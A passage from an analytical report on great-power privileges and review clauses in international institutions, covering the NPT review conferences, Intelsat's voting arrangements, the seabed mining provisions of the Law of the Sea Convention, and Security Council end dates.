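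On the evening of 22 May, Viet announced that there was no agreement and withdrew the draft. He could have put the text to the conference and made one side block it in public, but Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, an account by an observer of the final day, explains that Viet chose to spare both sides. The American delegate blamed Iran, and Iran's delegate accused the United States, Britain and France of violating their own disarmament obligations. The dispute over Iran may only have been the last one delegates reached. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), another dispute might have prevented agreement on the document anyway, and Elbahtimy found many of the treaty's traditional supporters indifferent to such a diluted text.

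The United States then proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision. Under the final draft, the nuclear-weapon states would discuss their national reports on disarmament with the other parties, but Viet had already limited these discussions to the next cycle and made them private. Japan supported the proposal, while Russia and China opposed it. China argued that the conference could not adopt one part of a package alone. The next conference will meet in 2031.

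### Why failure puts so little pressure on the five

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded journalists that evening that the parties' legal obligations remained in force. She meant this as reassurance, but those continuing obligations help explain why critics of the five nuclear-weapon states have so little leverage at a review. If the delegates agree on nothing, the five keep their weapons and the other parties must still do without them. Inspectors continue to visit the other parties' nuclear plants, and the parties meet again in five years.

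The critics lose more from a failed review conference than the five nuclear-weapon states do. The 2026 draft would at least have reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010. The five could keep removing what they disliked because the critics' only threat was to reject a document they wanted more than the five did. The conference's rules allow a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but a majority that outvoted the five would have no way to make them disarm.

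Before 1995, when the treaty still had an expiry date, two of the four review conferences agreed on a final document, those of 1975 and 1985. That is a better rate than the two out of six after 1995, but there have been too few conferences for the difference to prove anything. The progress on the test ban just before the 1995 vote is better evidence that a deadline helped.

Dissatisfied states have one other means of pressure, which is to refuse new obligations. Brazil and Egypt have never accepted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access, and Brazil's 2008 defence strategy made the country's acceptance of further restrictions conditional on progress in disarmament. Such refusals do some harm to the interests of the five nuclear-weapon states, but they also make the treaty less useful to everybody.

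### What a lapse might have cost

Defenders of the extension can point to the treaty's membership, which grew from 178 parties in 1995 to 191 by the UN's current count. That count includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. No other party has announced its withdrawal. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than analysts feared in the 1960s, as Chatham House notes. The treaty is not the only reason, since many governments never wanted a bomb and others relied on American protection.

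The extension alone did not determine the size of the arsenals. Their total size began to fall after 1986 because the United States and the Soviet Union were ending the Cold War, and the fall slowed after the largest cuts. Relations between the powers then worsened, and China began a rapid build-up. A vote on the treaty in 2020 seems unlikely to have prevented either.

A lapse, on the other hand, would have done immediate harm by ending most inspection agreements with the IAEA, because the standard agreement lasts only as long as a state is a party to the treaty. If the parties had chosen a single 25-year extension in 1995, it would have run out in 2020, when delegates could not travel to New York because of the coronavirus pandemic. The parties postponed that year's review conference until August 2022.

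Some governments and experts argue that even a failed review does the treaty no harm, since inspections continue as before. Elbahtimy calls this "self-soothing", arguing that a treaty's strength depends on its parties' continued acceptance and that three failures in a row have weakened this treaty. The parties have not left, so any damage must show up elsewhere, perhaps in how firmly they react when one of them breaks the rules. Even if he is right, the harm is gradual and falls on all the parties, so it gives the five nuclear-weapon states no particular reason to concede anything at the next review.

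### What dissatisfied states did instead

The frustrated majority used the General Assembly to bypass the nuclear-weapon states, as it did over the test ban and the Middle East. In 2016, after three international meetings on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, the Assembly voted to begin negotiations on a ban.

On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in January 2021. It forbids its parties to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, with no exemption for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Starting a new treaty avoided the veto that those five have over amendments to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the new treaty binds only the states that join it, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined. It has unlimited duration, so its supporters evidently did not see a fixed term as the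 remedy for what had gone wrong in 1995.

The ban treaty's parties held their first review conference from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The treaty then had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, and 46 other countries sent observers, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. The parties agreed on a programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but put off creating a trust fund.

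The ban's supporters describe it as a complement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and have not left the older treaty. No government seems to be campaigning to reopen the 1995 extension, and such a campaign would have little chance because each of the five nuclear-weapon states could block the necessary amendment.

Iran is now the party closest to leaving the treaty. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer it to the Security Council for breaking its inspection obligations, with 23 of the 35 members in favour and Russia, China and Niger against. Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* reported that lawmakers then submitted a bill to withdraw. Its sponsor said that after two attacks on the country, membership brought "nothing but losses". Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said Iran remained committed to not building nuclear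 weapons but might withdraw in response to American and Israeli threats.

In November the chairman of the Iranian parliament's security committee said that lawmakers would pass the withdrawal bill quickly once the state had decided to leave the treaty, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. Iran objects mainly to the attacks and the inspections, and much less to the slow pace of disarmament. If it gives notice, other governments will have three months to persuade it to stay.

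## Intelsat: a temporary American majority that was cut back on schedule

The United States held a great-power privilege in satellite communications for eight and a half years and then gave up most of it. Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built the first worldwide system of communications satellites. An interim agreement of August 1964 gave the United States a majority of the votes, made an American company, Comsat, the manager, and required a conference on lasting arrangements. That conference produced a new agreement, which took effect in February 1973, limited the American vote to 40 per cent and ended Comsat's role as manager in 1979.

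### Why the United States chose to share

In early 1961 the Soviet Union led the space race, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites. Two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President John F. Kennedy asked his aides what could be done, and in May he promised Congress a moon landing and a global satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history that draws lessons for AI, says Washington also wanted the system in order to gain influence in developing countries and to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a satellite monopoly.

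AT&T carried almost all international calls from the United States and was working on medium-altitude satellites. These move across the sky, so a network would have needed many of them, along with expensive ground stations. Most of the traffic was with Europe, and AT&T had little commercial reason to serve Africa or Asia. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations. The Pentagon liked this system because troops might be able to take the stations with them. According to *Satellite Communications, Organizational Arrangements, and the Global Context of Entrepreneurial Activity*, a paper in business history, Kennedy's administration overturned its predecessor's policy of treating satellites as an extension of the regulated telephone business.

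In the Communications Satellite Act of 1962, Congress provided for a private company to set up a global satellite system together with other countries. COMSAT (1978), the company's account of its first fifteen years, dates the company's founding to 1 February 1963. Telephone and telegraph carriers could own half the shares and the public the other half, and the president appointed three of the fifteen directors.

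The United States had the money and technology to build the system alone. Comsat raised $200 million from investors and had ordered its first satellite before other governments signed anything. But a satellite link needs a ground station at both ends, so other countries had to build stations or let Americans build them. An international body in which every state had one vote allocated the radio frequencies. A system imposed by the United States would also have been poor propaganda.

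Within a month of the Act, Washington had decided to keep the United Nations and the developing countries out of the negotiations, because it expected them to demand equal votes and feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays. It negotiated with the western Europeans, who bargained as a bloc, and it insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to them. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology.

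The Europeans accepted American control in return for a promise to renegotiate. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen the Europeans' position later, much as the African coffee growers counted on larger harvests to strengthen theirs. Forethought reports that the American negotiators saw the promise as a concession they had to make to get control, and tried to make the interim period as long as possible. They cared most about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite, and were willing to give up influence over the later ones.

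### The votes of 1964

Each member's quota set its share of the costs and ownership and its votes on the governing committee. The negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American quota by including calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) lists the quotas of the nineteen founding members. The United States had 61.0 per cent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75, Italy 2.2, and Japan and Switzerland 2.0 each. The other ten founders, all European, had 1.1 per cent or less each.

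When new members joined, every founder's quota shrank in proportion, but newcomers could never take more than 17 per cent in all. Each founder would therefore keep at least 83 per cent of its original quota, which for the United States meant 50.6 per cent of the total (61.0 × 0.83). Forethought gives a starting share of 60.1 per cent and a floor of 50.5. Of the two starting shares, only the treaty's 61.0 per cent guarantees a majority, because 60.1 could have fallen to 49.9.

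The committee was supposed to seek unanimity, and most of its decisions were unanimous. If it failed to agree, a majority of the votes cast was enough for ordinary business, so the United States could win alone. Its allies had more say over fourteen matters, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches, charges to users and Comsat's fee. These needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 73.5 in total at the start. The other members had only 39 votes, so none of the fourteen could pass without the United States.

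American officials had to find the 12.5 votes among their allies. If 60 days passed without a decision, the requirement fell to 8.5 votes, but only for decisions needed for the first satellites and for basic global coverage, which the parties hoped to achieve in 1967. The table shows which partners could supply the votes under the original quotas.

| Partners of the United States | Their combined votes | Enough for 12.5? | Enough for 8.5 after 60 days? |
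|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8.4 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
| France and West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| Canada, Australia, Japan, Italy and Switzerland | 12.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Britain and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |

Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly the number of votes the United States needed after 60 days, and Britain was a tenth of a point short. This was probably not an accident. The founding European members had 30.5 votes, so they could block a major decision for 60 days by voting together. After that, the United States could go ahead with its three non-European partners on anything the first global system required.

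The Europeans' position also weakened as membership grew, because the thresholds of 12.5 and 8.5 votes stayed fixed while the founders' quotas shrank and newcomers gained votes. Once non-European newcomers held about 4.4 per cent of the quotas, they and the three non-European founders could together supply 12.5 votes, so in principle the United States could pass even a major decision without any European support.

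### The promise to renegotiate

Article IX of the interim agreement required the committee to report on lasting arrangements within a year after the global system began operating, and by 1 January 1969 at the latest. The report had to represent "all shades of opinion" and consider whether to make the interim arrangements permanent or to create an organisation with a general conference and an international staff. The United States then had to convene a conference within three months. The parties agreed to seek a new agreement as early as practicable, aiming for it to take effect by 1 January 1970.

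The article also required any new arrangements to be open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments, and allow every party to contribute to general policy. The last requirement would have been hard to meet if a single member had continued to decide ordinary business alone.

Under Article XV, the interim agreement was to stay in effect until the new arrangements entered into force. If the talks had failed, the United States would have kept its majority and its veto over the fourteen major matters, and Comsat would have continued to manage the satellites, with no time limit. The other members could not have changed the voting rules through the committee either, because amendments to the companion agreement on finance and contracts needed the committee's recommendation, which the United States could veto as one of the fourteen matters.

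A dissatisfied member's only option was to withdraw, which required three months' notice. A departing member had to pay its share of costs already committed, and the agreement had no provision for refunding the member's investment.

The interim agreement had a review clause, although people often describe the American majority as if it had an expiry date. The target date for a new agreement was 1 January 1970, and when it passed without one, the United States kept its majority for another three years. The dates for the report and the conference were firmer, and both were met.

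### The talks of 1969 to 1971

The committee delivered its report in December 1968. The American government had been working on its position for more than a year and had submitted a paper, *Definitive Arrangements for INTELSAT*, to the committee in October 1967.

The conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969 and lasted four weeks. The list of its papers, *Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements for the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium* (1969), shows how much the membership had changed. During the session Guatemala became the 68th member. Canada, West Germany and India jointly submitted proposals on the organisation's structure and management and on voting in its governing body. France submitted a paper on the idea of a single system and another with Belgium on international management. The Soviet Union, which had not joined, sent observers.

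The United States had included Canada in the 1964 negotiations as a counterweight to Europe, but Canada was now drafting alternatives with West Germany. Japan and Australia, the other two counterweights, later wrote the compromise that broke the deadlock and presented it at the second conference, in February and March 1970. A working group spent the rest of the year turning it into a treaty. The third and last conference opened on 14 April 1971 and agreed on the text in May.

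The quotas governed decisions in the committee, but Article IX did not extend them to the conferences, where each government had one vote. According to Forethought, delegates at the final session needed a two-thirds majority to amend any part of the text that was still unresolved. The United States thus went from 61 per cent of the votes in the committee to one vote among several dozen at the conferences. Neither it nor the Europeans, who were now a minority of the members, could write the new agreement alone.

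### What the new agreement changed

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1971. It replaced the committee with a board of about twenty governors, plus up to five more for regional groups of small members. It also created an Assembly of Parties, in which each state had one vote and matters of substance required a two-thirds majority.

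| | Interim agreement (1964) | Definitive agreement (1973) |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61.0 per cent, never below 50.6 | At most 40 per cent |
| Ordinary business | The United States could decide alone | Same rule as for major decisions |
| Major decisions | American votes plus 12.5, or 8.5 after 60 days on some | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat until February 1979, then Intelsat's own staff |
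| Separate satellite systems | Contrary to the aim of a single system | Possible after consultation |

The votes now followed each member's actual use of the satellites instead of an estimate made in 1964. As other countries' traffic grew, the American share of the votes would fall without further negotiation. Until then the cap kept it at 40 per cent, and the other governors divided the excess equally. If the United States had accounted for 50 per cent of the traffic, for example, it would have had to provide half the capital but could have cast only 40 per cent of the votes.

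The American veto ended because the board could also pass a decision with the support of all governors but three, however many votes those three held. The cap alone would have left the veto in place, since with 40 per cent against a proposal, the other governors had at most 60 per cent, short of two-thirds. On a board of 24, 21 governors could now pass a decision, so the United States needed three more governors on its side to block one. To pass a decision itself, it needed at least three partners with a combined 26.7 per cent of the vote, more than twice the old requirement.

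Comsat's contract to manage the satellites had a sunset clause, under which it would expire without a vote six years after the agreement entered into force. The agreement also set a deadline for each step of the handover. The governors had four years to report on a permanent structure, and the Assembly had five years to adopt one. A Director General was to take office by the end of 1976 and supervise Comsat for the rest of its contract.

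Members that wanted their own satellites also gained more freedom. A member planning a domestic system only had to consult the governors about technical compatibility. One planning an international system had to consult the Assembly, which also considered whether the system would do Intelsat significant economic harm. In both cases the result was a recommendation that the member could ignore. The United States had proposed keeping the ban on regional systems, but the proposal failed.

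The United States kept the headquarters in Washington and the largest vote of any member. According to a note in the United Nations Treaty Series' copy of the agreement (1981), the new agreement could take effect only after two-thirds of the interim members had accepted it, and those members had to hold at least two-thirds of the quotas. The United States still held more than half of the quotas, so it could have blocked the new agreement by declining to join.

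### Why the United States gave way

Under Intelsat's rules, as under the UN Charter, the privileged state could stop a conference's changes from taking effect. The permanent members of the Security Council have kept their veto this way, but the United States ratified a reduction of its own power in Intelsat.

Part of the explanation is that Article IX set a deadline and said who had to convene the conference. The UN committee responsible for arranging a Charter conference could keep waiting for "auspicious" circumstances, but the satellite committee had to report by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call the meeting. Once delegates were in Washington, extending the American majority would have needed their agreement. However, the parties were obliged only to hold a conference and seek a result, so the American delegation could have rejected every proposal and kept its majority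 under Article XV.

The majority was also worth less to the United States in 1971 than in 1964. The early decisions that mattered most to American officials had gone their way. Intelsat used geostationary satellites, launched the first in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. With the technology already chosen, the United States could more easily share control over running the system. The security stakes were also low, because the armed forces used separate satellites for secret communications, and the new agreement exempted facilities built solely for national security. By contrast, a permanent member that gave up its veto would lose protection against every future decision of the Security Council.

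Forethought documents American thinking in the early 1960s much more fully than in 1971, so this ranking of motives is partly inference. But American officials had expected from the start to have less influence under the lasting arrangements. They also had a reason to honour the bargain, because they had created Intelsat largely to win over other countries, and an openly permanent American majority would have undermined that purpose.

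A different explanation starts from what the other members could do without Intelsat. The political scientist Phillip Lipscy, who uses Intelsat as one of his cases in *Renegotiating the World Order*, argues that whether an international institution adjusts to shifts in power or resists them depends heavily on its field. If newcomers can set up a rival cheaply and the service doesn't depend on everyone using the same provider, the institution must accommodate dissatisfied members or lose them. If rivals are expensive and everyone needs to be in one network, members have no good alternative, and the leading states can keep their privileges.

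Satellites in 1964 belonged to the second type. Only the two superpowers could launch them, and a telephone network is worth more the more countries it reaches, which fits the one-sided terms of that year. By 1971 the balance had begun to shift. France and West Germany were building their own communications satellite, Symphonie, and Canada launched one for domestic calls in November 1972. Both projects relied on American rockets, so the United States still had leverage over its potential competitors. The European telephone administrations could also turn to undersea cables, which they already shared with AT&T. The State Department was concerned even before 1964 that new cables might ruin the satellite business, and Washington had by then pressed AT&T to favour satellites.

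Lipscy's argument accounts for some of the American concessions, especially the looser rules on separate systems, which gave members a reason to stay even while they built their own. It seems to explain the voting cap less well. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite traffic for more than a decade, and the Soviet rival, Intersputnik, founded in 1971, remained small. Few members could therefore have left at once if the United States had insisted on its majority. But they could have bought fewer satellite circuits and put more money into cables and regional projects, and the United States needed their ground stations for its own calls.

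The theory fits the later history better. Vizas's *The Reality of Change, Satellite Technology, Economics, and Institutional Resistance* describes how national and regional systems joined the global one during the 1970s. *Communication Breakdown?*, a study of Intelsat's privatisation, reports that it faced substantial private competition by the late 1980s. In the 1990s it lost much of its telephone traffic to fibre-optic cables. Competition on the busy routes forced it to cut prices, and because it had to charge all customers the same rate for the same service, it had to cut them for developing countries too. With the Cold War over, the United States no longer had the same reason to support a system built to win friends. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

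## The seabed treaty: a review conference removed to meet American objections

In Intelsat the United States could have stopped its partners from cutting its vote, but chose not to. It would have had no such power under the review clause in the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which allowed three-quarters of the parties to rewrite the rules for mining the deep seabed and bind the rest. The United States refused to join. In 1994 the other governments gave up the review and made several other concessions, but the United States has still not joined.

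### The seabed and the Council that governs it

The Convention covers nearly every use of the sea. Its Part XI governs the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which no state may claim and which the Convention declares the common heritage of mankind. Nodules rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on parts of this seabed, especially in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between Hawaii and Mexico. To collect them, a company needs a sponsoring state and a contract from the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica.

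In the 1970s negotiations, developing countries wanted the Authority to do the mining itself, through a company called the Enterprise, while industrial countries wanted access for their own firms. Under the compromise both would mine, and each private applicant had to offer enough seabed for two mines, one of them reserved for the Authority. Nobody knew how this would work out, so it was natural to include a later review. Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, suggested reviews about every 25 years.

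Every member of the Authority has one vote in its Assembly, but a Council of 36 approves the contracts and drafts the mining rules. Under the 1982 text, half the Council's seats went to regions and half to states with a particular stake in the minerals. Four seats were for large consumers of the minerals, and one of those was reserved for the largest. This reserved seat, which the negotiators created with the United States in mind, was the treaty's great-power privilege.

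The seat carried a single vote, so its value depended on the voting rules. Many important decisions needed a three-quarters majority, which ten opponents could prevent if all 36 members voted. But the Council could adopt mining rules and amendments to Part XI only by consensus, so any member could block them with a formal objection. The largest consumer was the only state always guaranteed a seat.

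### How Article 155 worked

The review conference offered a way around that veto. Article 155 set out four steps:

1. The Assembly had to call a conference 15 years after commercial mining began, counting from 1 January of that year.
2. The conference would try to agree on changes by consensus.
3. If it had not agreed after five years, three-quarters of all the parties could adopt amendments during the next 12 months.
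4. Those amendments would bind every party 12 months after three-quarters had ratified them.

The conference had to consider whether mining had benefited mankind as a whole, whether anyone had monopolised it, and whether the reserved areas had been used as much as the others. It could not abolish the Authority or affect existing contracts, but it could otherwise change the terms on which anyone mined, for example by favouring the Enterprise. It is less clear whether it could have changed the Council, because the conference's remit was the "system of exploration and exploitation".

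| Way to amend the mining provisions | Who had to agree | Could one Council member block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment, 1982 text | The whole Council, then the Assembly, then three-quarters of the parties by ratification | Yes |
| Review conference, 1982 text | Three-quarters of the parties, first by vote and then by ratification | No |
| Any amendment since 1994 | The same as for an ordinary amendment in 1982 | Yes |

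Unlike Article 109 of the UN Charter, Article 155 gave no single state a veto over the result. A deadlock would have helped the dissatisfied states, because after five years without agreement they would have had the right to outvote the rest. An outvoted state could still have left the Convention on a year's notice, but it would also have given up the provisions on shipping and fishing.

### The American objection

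Ronald Reagan's administration spent most of 1981 reviewing the draft. In a statement of 29 January 1982, Reagan accepted most of it but not the mining provisions, and listed six objectives for changing them (Reagan Library, 1982). One was that no amendment should take effect until the participating states had approved it, which for the United States required the Senate's consent. The others concerned access to the minerals, influence over decisions, precedents for other organisations, and terms the Senate could accept, such as no forced transfer of private technology.

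The United States had insisted on the same control over amendments to the UN Charter in 1945. With the seabed treaty, it also had a commercial reason. Article 155 protected existing contracts, but a company that had spent decades developing the technology might have had to accept much worse terms for its next site.

Supporters of the clause could reasonably reply that the Senate would have consented to Article 155 when it consented to the Convention, just as every ordinary member of the UN accepts that a two-thirds majority can amend the Charter over its objection. But the Senate would have been approving changes it could not see, and the United States expected to be in the minority. Three-quarters of the conference's roughly 150 participating states was 113, and the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc, had about 120 members, enough to reach that majority if they voted together.

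The last negotiating session opened in New York on 8 March 1982. A draft of the State Department's *Report of the United States Delegation to the Eleventh Session* (1982) describes how little bargaining took place. The Americans presented a book of amendments, but the Group of 77 would not negotiate on it. Eleven mostly small western states, including Canada, Australia and Sweden, offered a compromise, which the Americans thought fell well short on the review conference and the Council. In early April Washington relaxed two other demands, including one that would have given it and a few allies power over the Council's adoption of mining rules.

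Substantive talks on the mining provisions lasted a day and a half, at the end of April. The conference's president, Tommy Koh of Singapore, then guaranteed the Council seat for the largest consumer and raised the majority needed to bring the review conference's amendments into force from two-thirds to three-quarters. With 150 parties, 38 states could block an amendment instead of 51. The higher threshold made the review harder to use but left the United States without a veto, and its delegation concluded that the text met none of Reagan's objectives.

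The United States demanded a vote, and on 30 April the conference adopted the Convention by 130 to 4, with 17 abstentions. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela joined the United States in voting against it, and the abstainers included Britain, West Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union. On 9 July Reagan announced that the United States would not sign.

The review clause may not have been decisive. *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group that opposes the Convention, quotes Reagan's diary for 29 June 1982, in which he wrote that he would not sign "even without seabed mining provisions". This contradicts his January promise to support a treaty that met his objectives, and suggests that by the summer no redrafting of Article 155 would have been enough on its own. The foundation also reads the January statement as an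 objection to more than the mining provisions, but this is less convincing because Reagan introduced the six objectives as changes to those provisions.

### The concessions of 1994

Developing countries supplied nearly all of the 60 ratifications that brought the Convention into force on 16 November 1994. Without the industrial states, the Authority would have had few large contributors and hardly any prospective miners. Enthusiasm for state-run mining had also faded by then. The UN Secretary-General had held informal consultations since 1990, and on 28 July 1994 the General Assembly adopted their result, the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994). States must read it together with Part XI, and it prevails wherever the two conflict.

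Section 4 of its annex removes the compulsory review conference, its decision procedure and the three-quarters vote. The Assembly may instead review the mining system at any time, but only if the Council recommends it. Any amendment must follow the ordinary procedure, which first requires consensus in the Council. A separate duty to review the Authority's work every five years remains in force but gives the majority no new power to change the treaty.

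The 1982 text reserved a Council seat for the largest consumer of the minerals, so the seat could have passed from one country to another. Today it would almost certainly go to China. The 1994 text also changed this rule, giving the seat to the state that had the largest economy on the day the Convention entered into force. That was the United States, and the seat will stay reserved for it however the world economy changes. With the consensus rule still in place, the United States as a Council member could block any amendment to the mining provisions for as long as it stayed a party.

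For most other decisions, the Council now votes by chambers. The consumers, the investors and the exporters each form a chamber of four, and the developing states elected by interest or by region form a fourth chamber. A substantive decision needs a two-thirds majority and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. Three consumer states can therefore stop a decision that the other 33 members support. The United States would need two allies in its chamber to block a decision, whereas on the largest questions the 1982 rules would have required nine allies across the Council.

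The rule for mining applications is even more favourable. If the Authority's technical commission recommends a contract, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. If the Council does not act within 60 days, the contract is normally approved. The Agreement also cancelled production limits, compulsory technology transfer and the members' duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine.

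One of the new privileges was made temporary. The five largest contributors to the Authority's budget are guaranteed places on its Finance Committee until the Authority can cover its administrative costs without members' contributions. The Council and Assembly must base their financial decisions on the committee's recommendations. The Authority has no mining revenue, so the five largest contributors still have guaranteed places more than thirty years later.

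### Who joined, and who did not

The United States signed the Agreement on 29 July 1994, the day after its adoption, and President Bill Clinton sent both treaties to the Senate that October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Law of the Sea Convention and U.S. Policy* (2006). Among other industrial states, Germany joined in 1994, France, Japan and China in 1996, and Russia and Britain in 1997. *Senate Executive Report 110-9* found that by October 2007 every member of NATO except Turkey and the United States was a party, and that most of them had waited for the 1994 Agreement.

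While the Senate considered the treaties, the United States was a provisional member of the Authority, a temporary status the Agreement offered to any state that had not yet ratified. Provisional members had the same rights as other members and the same duty to pay. After the Agreement entered into force in July 1996, this membership was due to end that November unless the Council extended it, which it could do for two years at most. The Council extended the American membership, which then lapsed on 16 November 1998 without any state having to propose ending it or win a vote. Losing membership did not lead the Senate to approve the treaties. The Foreign Relations Committee approved them in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate has never voted on them. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, the minimum needed to defeat a treaty if all 100 vote.

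None of the five permanent members of the Security Council bound itself to the original Article 155. France and China voted for the 1982 text and signed it, and the Soviet Union signed it too, but they ratified only after the Agreement had removed the review. This is fairly good evidence that great powers avoid a review that could change their position against their will. It isn't conclusive, because the Agreement also removed the other objections to Part XI, and China, which generally sided with the developing countries, may have delayed for reasons of its own.

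The concessions brought in most of the industrial states but not the United States, which had objected most strongly. The Convention's opponents in the Senate now make new arguments, for example that it would oblige the United States to share revenue from its outer continental shelf. The Agreement did not make the concessions depend on American ratification. It needed 40 states to enter into force, including seven from a list of countries with a stake in seabed mining, five of them developed, and it reached that number without the United States. A stricter condition would probably have kept Germany, Britain and Japan out as well. The developing countries thus permanently gave up the review in return for an American signature that would not bind the United States without the Senate's consent.

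The states that gave up the review conference lost less than one would have expected in 1982, because commercial mining has not begun anywhere and the 15-year period before the conference would still not have started. If mining began in 2027, the conference would meet in 2042 under the old clause, and no amendment could bind a state without its consent before 2048.

### Permits from Washington

American companies can also apply to mine the seabed under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which Congress passed in 1980 as an interim measure until an international treaty was ready. The Act remains in force because the United States never joined the treaty. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issued four exploration licences under the Act in 1984, and the arms company Lockheed Martin still holds two of them.

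President Donald Trump ordered NOAA to speed up permits in April 2025. In January 2026 the agency began accepting a single application for both exploration and commercial mining, and The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary the next day. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that the company wants to mine about 65,000 square kilometres in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. Part of this overlaps with areas its subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga have under contract with the Authority.

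At least half a dozen other companies have applied. Alberts and Alegría calculate in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that the American claims in the zone, granted or pending, cover about half as much seabed as the Authority's 17 contracts there. NOAA maintains that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, like navigation. The Authority, the European Commission and some Chinese officials dispute this. The United States can attend the Authority's meetings as an observer but has no vote.

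No company has an American mining permit yet. NOAA has certified one exploration application from The Metals Company's subsidiary, which means it considers the company qualified but has not granted a licence. Conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September 2026, arguing that the agency had withheld documents from the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026), a Reuters report, put the decision on the combined application in mid-December. PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) points out that this decision also concerns only certification, and that an environmental review and another round of public comments would follow.

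If NOAA grants a permit, American firms could mine without the Authority's approval, and the government would have less reason to want the reserved seat. But the Convention forbids its 171 parties to recognise rights to minerals taken from the international seabed outside its rules, and The Metals Company is looking at existing processing plants overseas.

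## Security Council privileges with an end date: peacekeeper immunity and the Iran snapback

The United States lost its provisional membership of the Seabed Authority in 1998 because the term ran out, and no state had to vote against it. The UN Security Council routinely sets similar end dates for peacekeeping missions, expert panels and some sanctions, and must vote again to continue them.

The Security Council has also put end dates on privileges. In 2002 the United States obtained a 12-month immunity from the new International Criminal Court for its peacekeepers, which the Council renewed once and then allowed to lapse. In 2015 the Council gave the states that had negotiated a nuclear deal with Iran a right to bring back UN sanctions, known as the snapback. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used that right in August 2025, before it was due to end in October.

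Both privileges extended beyond the permanent members. The immunity covered any country that had not joined the International Criminal Court, and Germany shared the snapback. But only a permanent member could have forced the Council to grant the immunity or been sure that the snapback would work.

### The reverse veto

A Council resolution without an end date stays in force until the Council adopts another resolution to cancel it, and any permanent member can veto the cancellation. One permanent member can therefore keep a measure in force against the wishes of the other fourteen members, a power the legal scholar David Caron called the "reverse veto" in 1993.

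*Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015) gives Iraq as an example. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States used its reverse veto to keep the Council from easing the sanctions on Iraq. The Council's authorisation of that war also had no end date, and the United States cited it in 2003 as a legal basis for invading. A shorter piece, *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal* (Galbraith, 2015), supposes that the Council would have ended the authorisation before the invasion if the authorisation had included an easier way to do so.

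An end date shifts the advantage to a measure's opponents. The measure expires unless at least nine members vote to renew it and no permanent member vetoes the renewal. In 2001, the Council put a one-year limit on some of its sanctions against Liberia, so critics of those sanctions could wait for them to expire.

Caron suggested another solution, in which the Council would write into a resolution that a large majority of its members could cancel it. No permanent member could then keep the resolution in force alone. When he raised the idea with a lawyer at a permanent member's mission, the reaction was "quick and dismissive".

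### Twelve months of immunity

The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, came into force on 1 July 2002. The court can try war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide, and it can try citizens of a country that has not joined if the crime took place in one that has. The United States had not joined and said it feared politically motivated prosecutions of its soldiers.

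The mandate of the peacekeeping mission in Bosnia was due for renewal at the end of June 2002, which gave the United States leverage, and it vetoed the renewal. The veto led to intense negotiations, according to Crimes of War (2002), and on 12 July the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1422. Canada and Mexico openly criticised the outcome, although Mexico had voted for it as a Council member.

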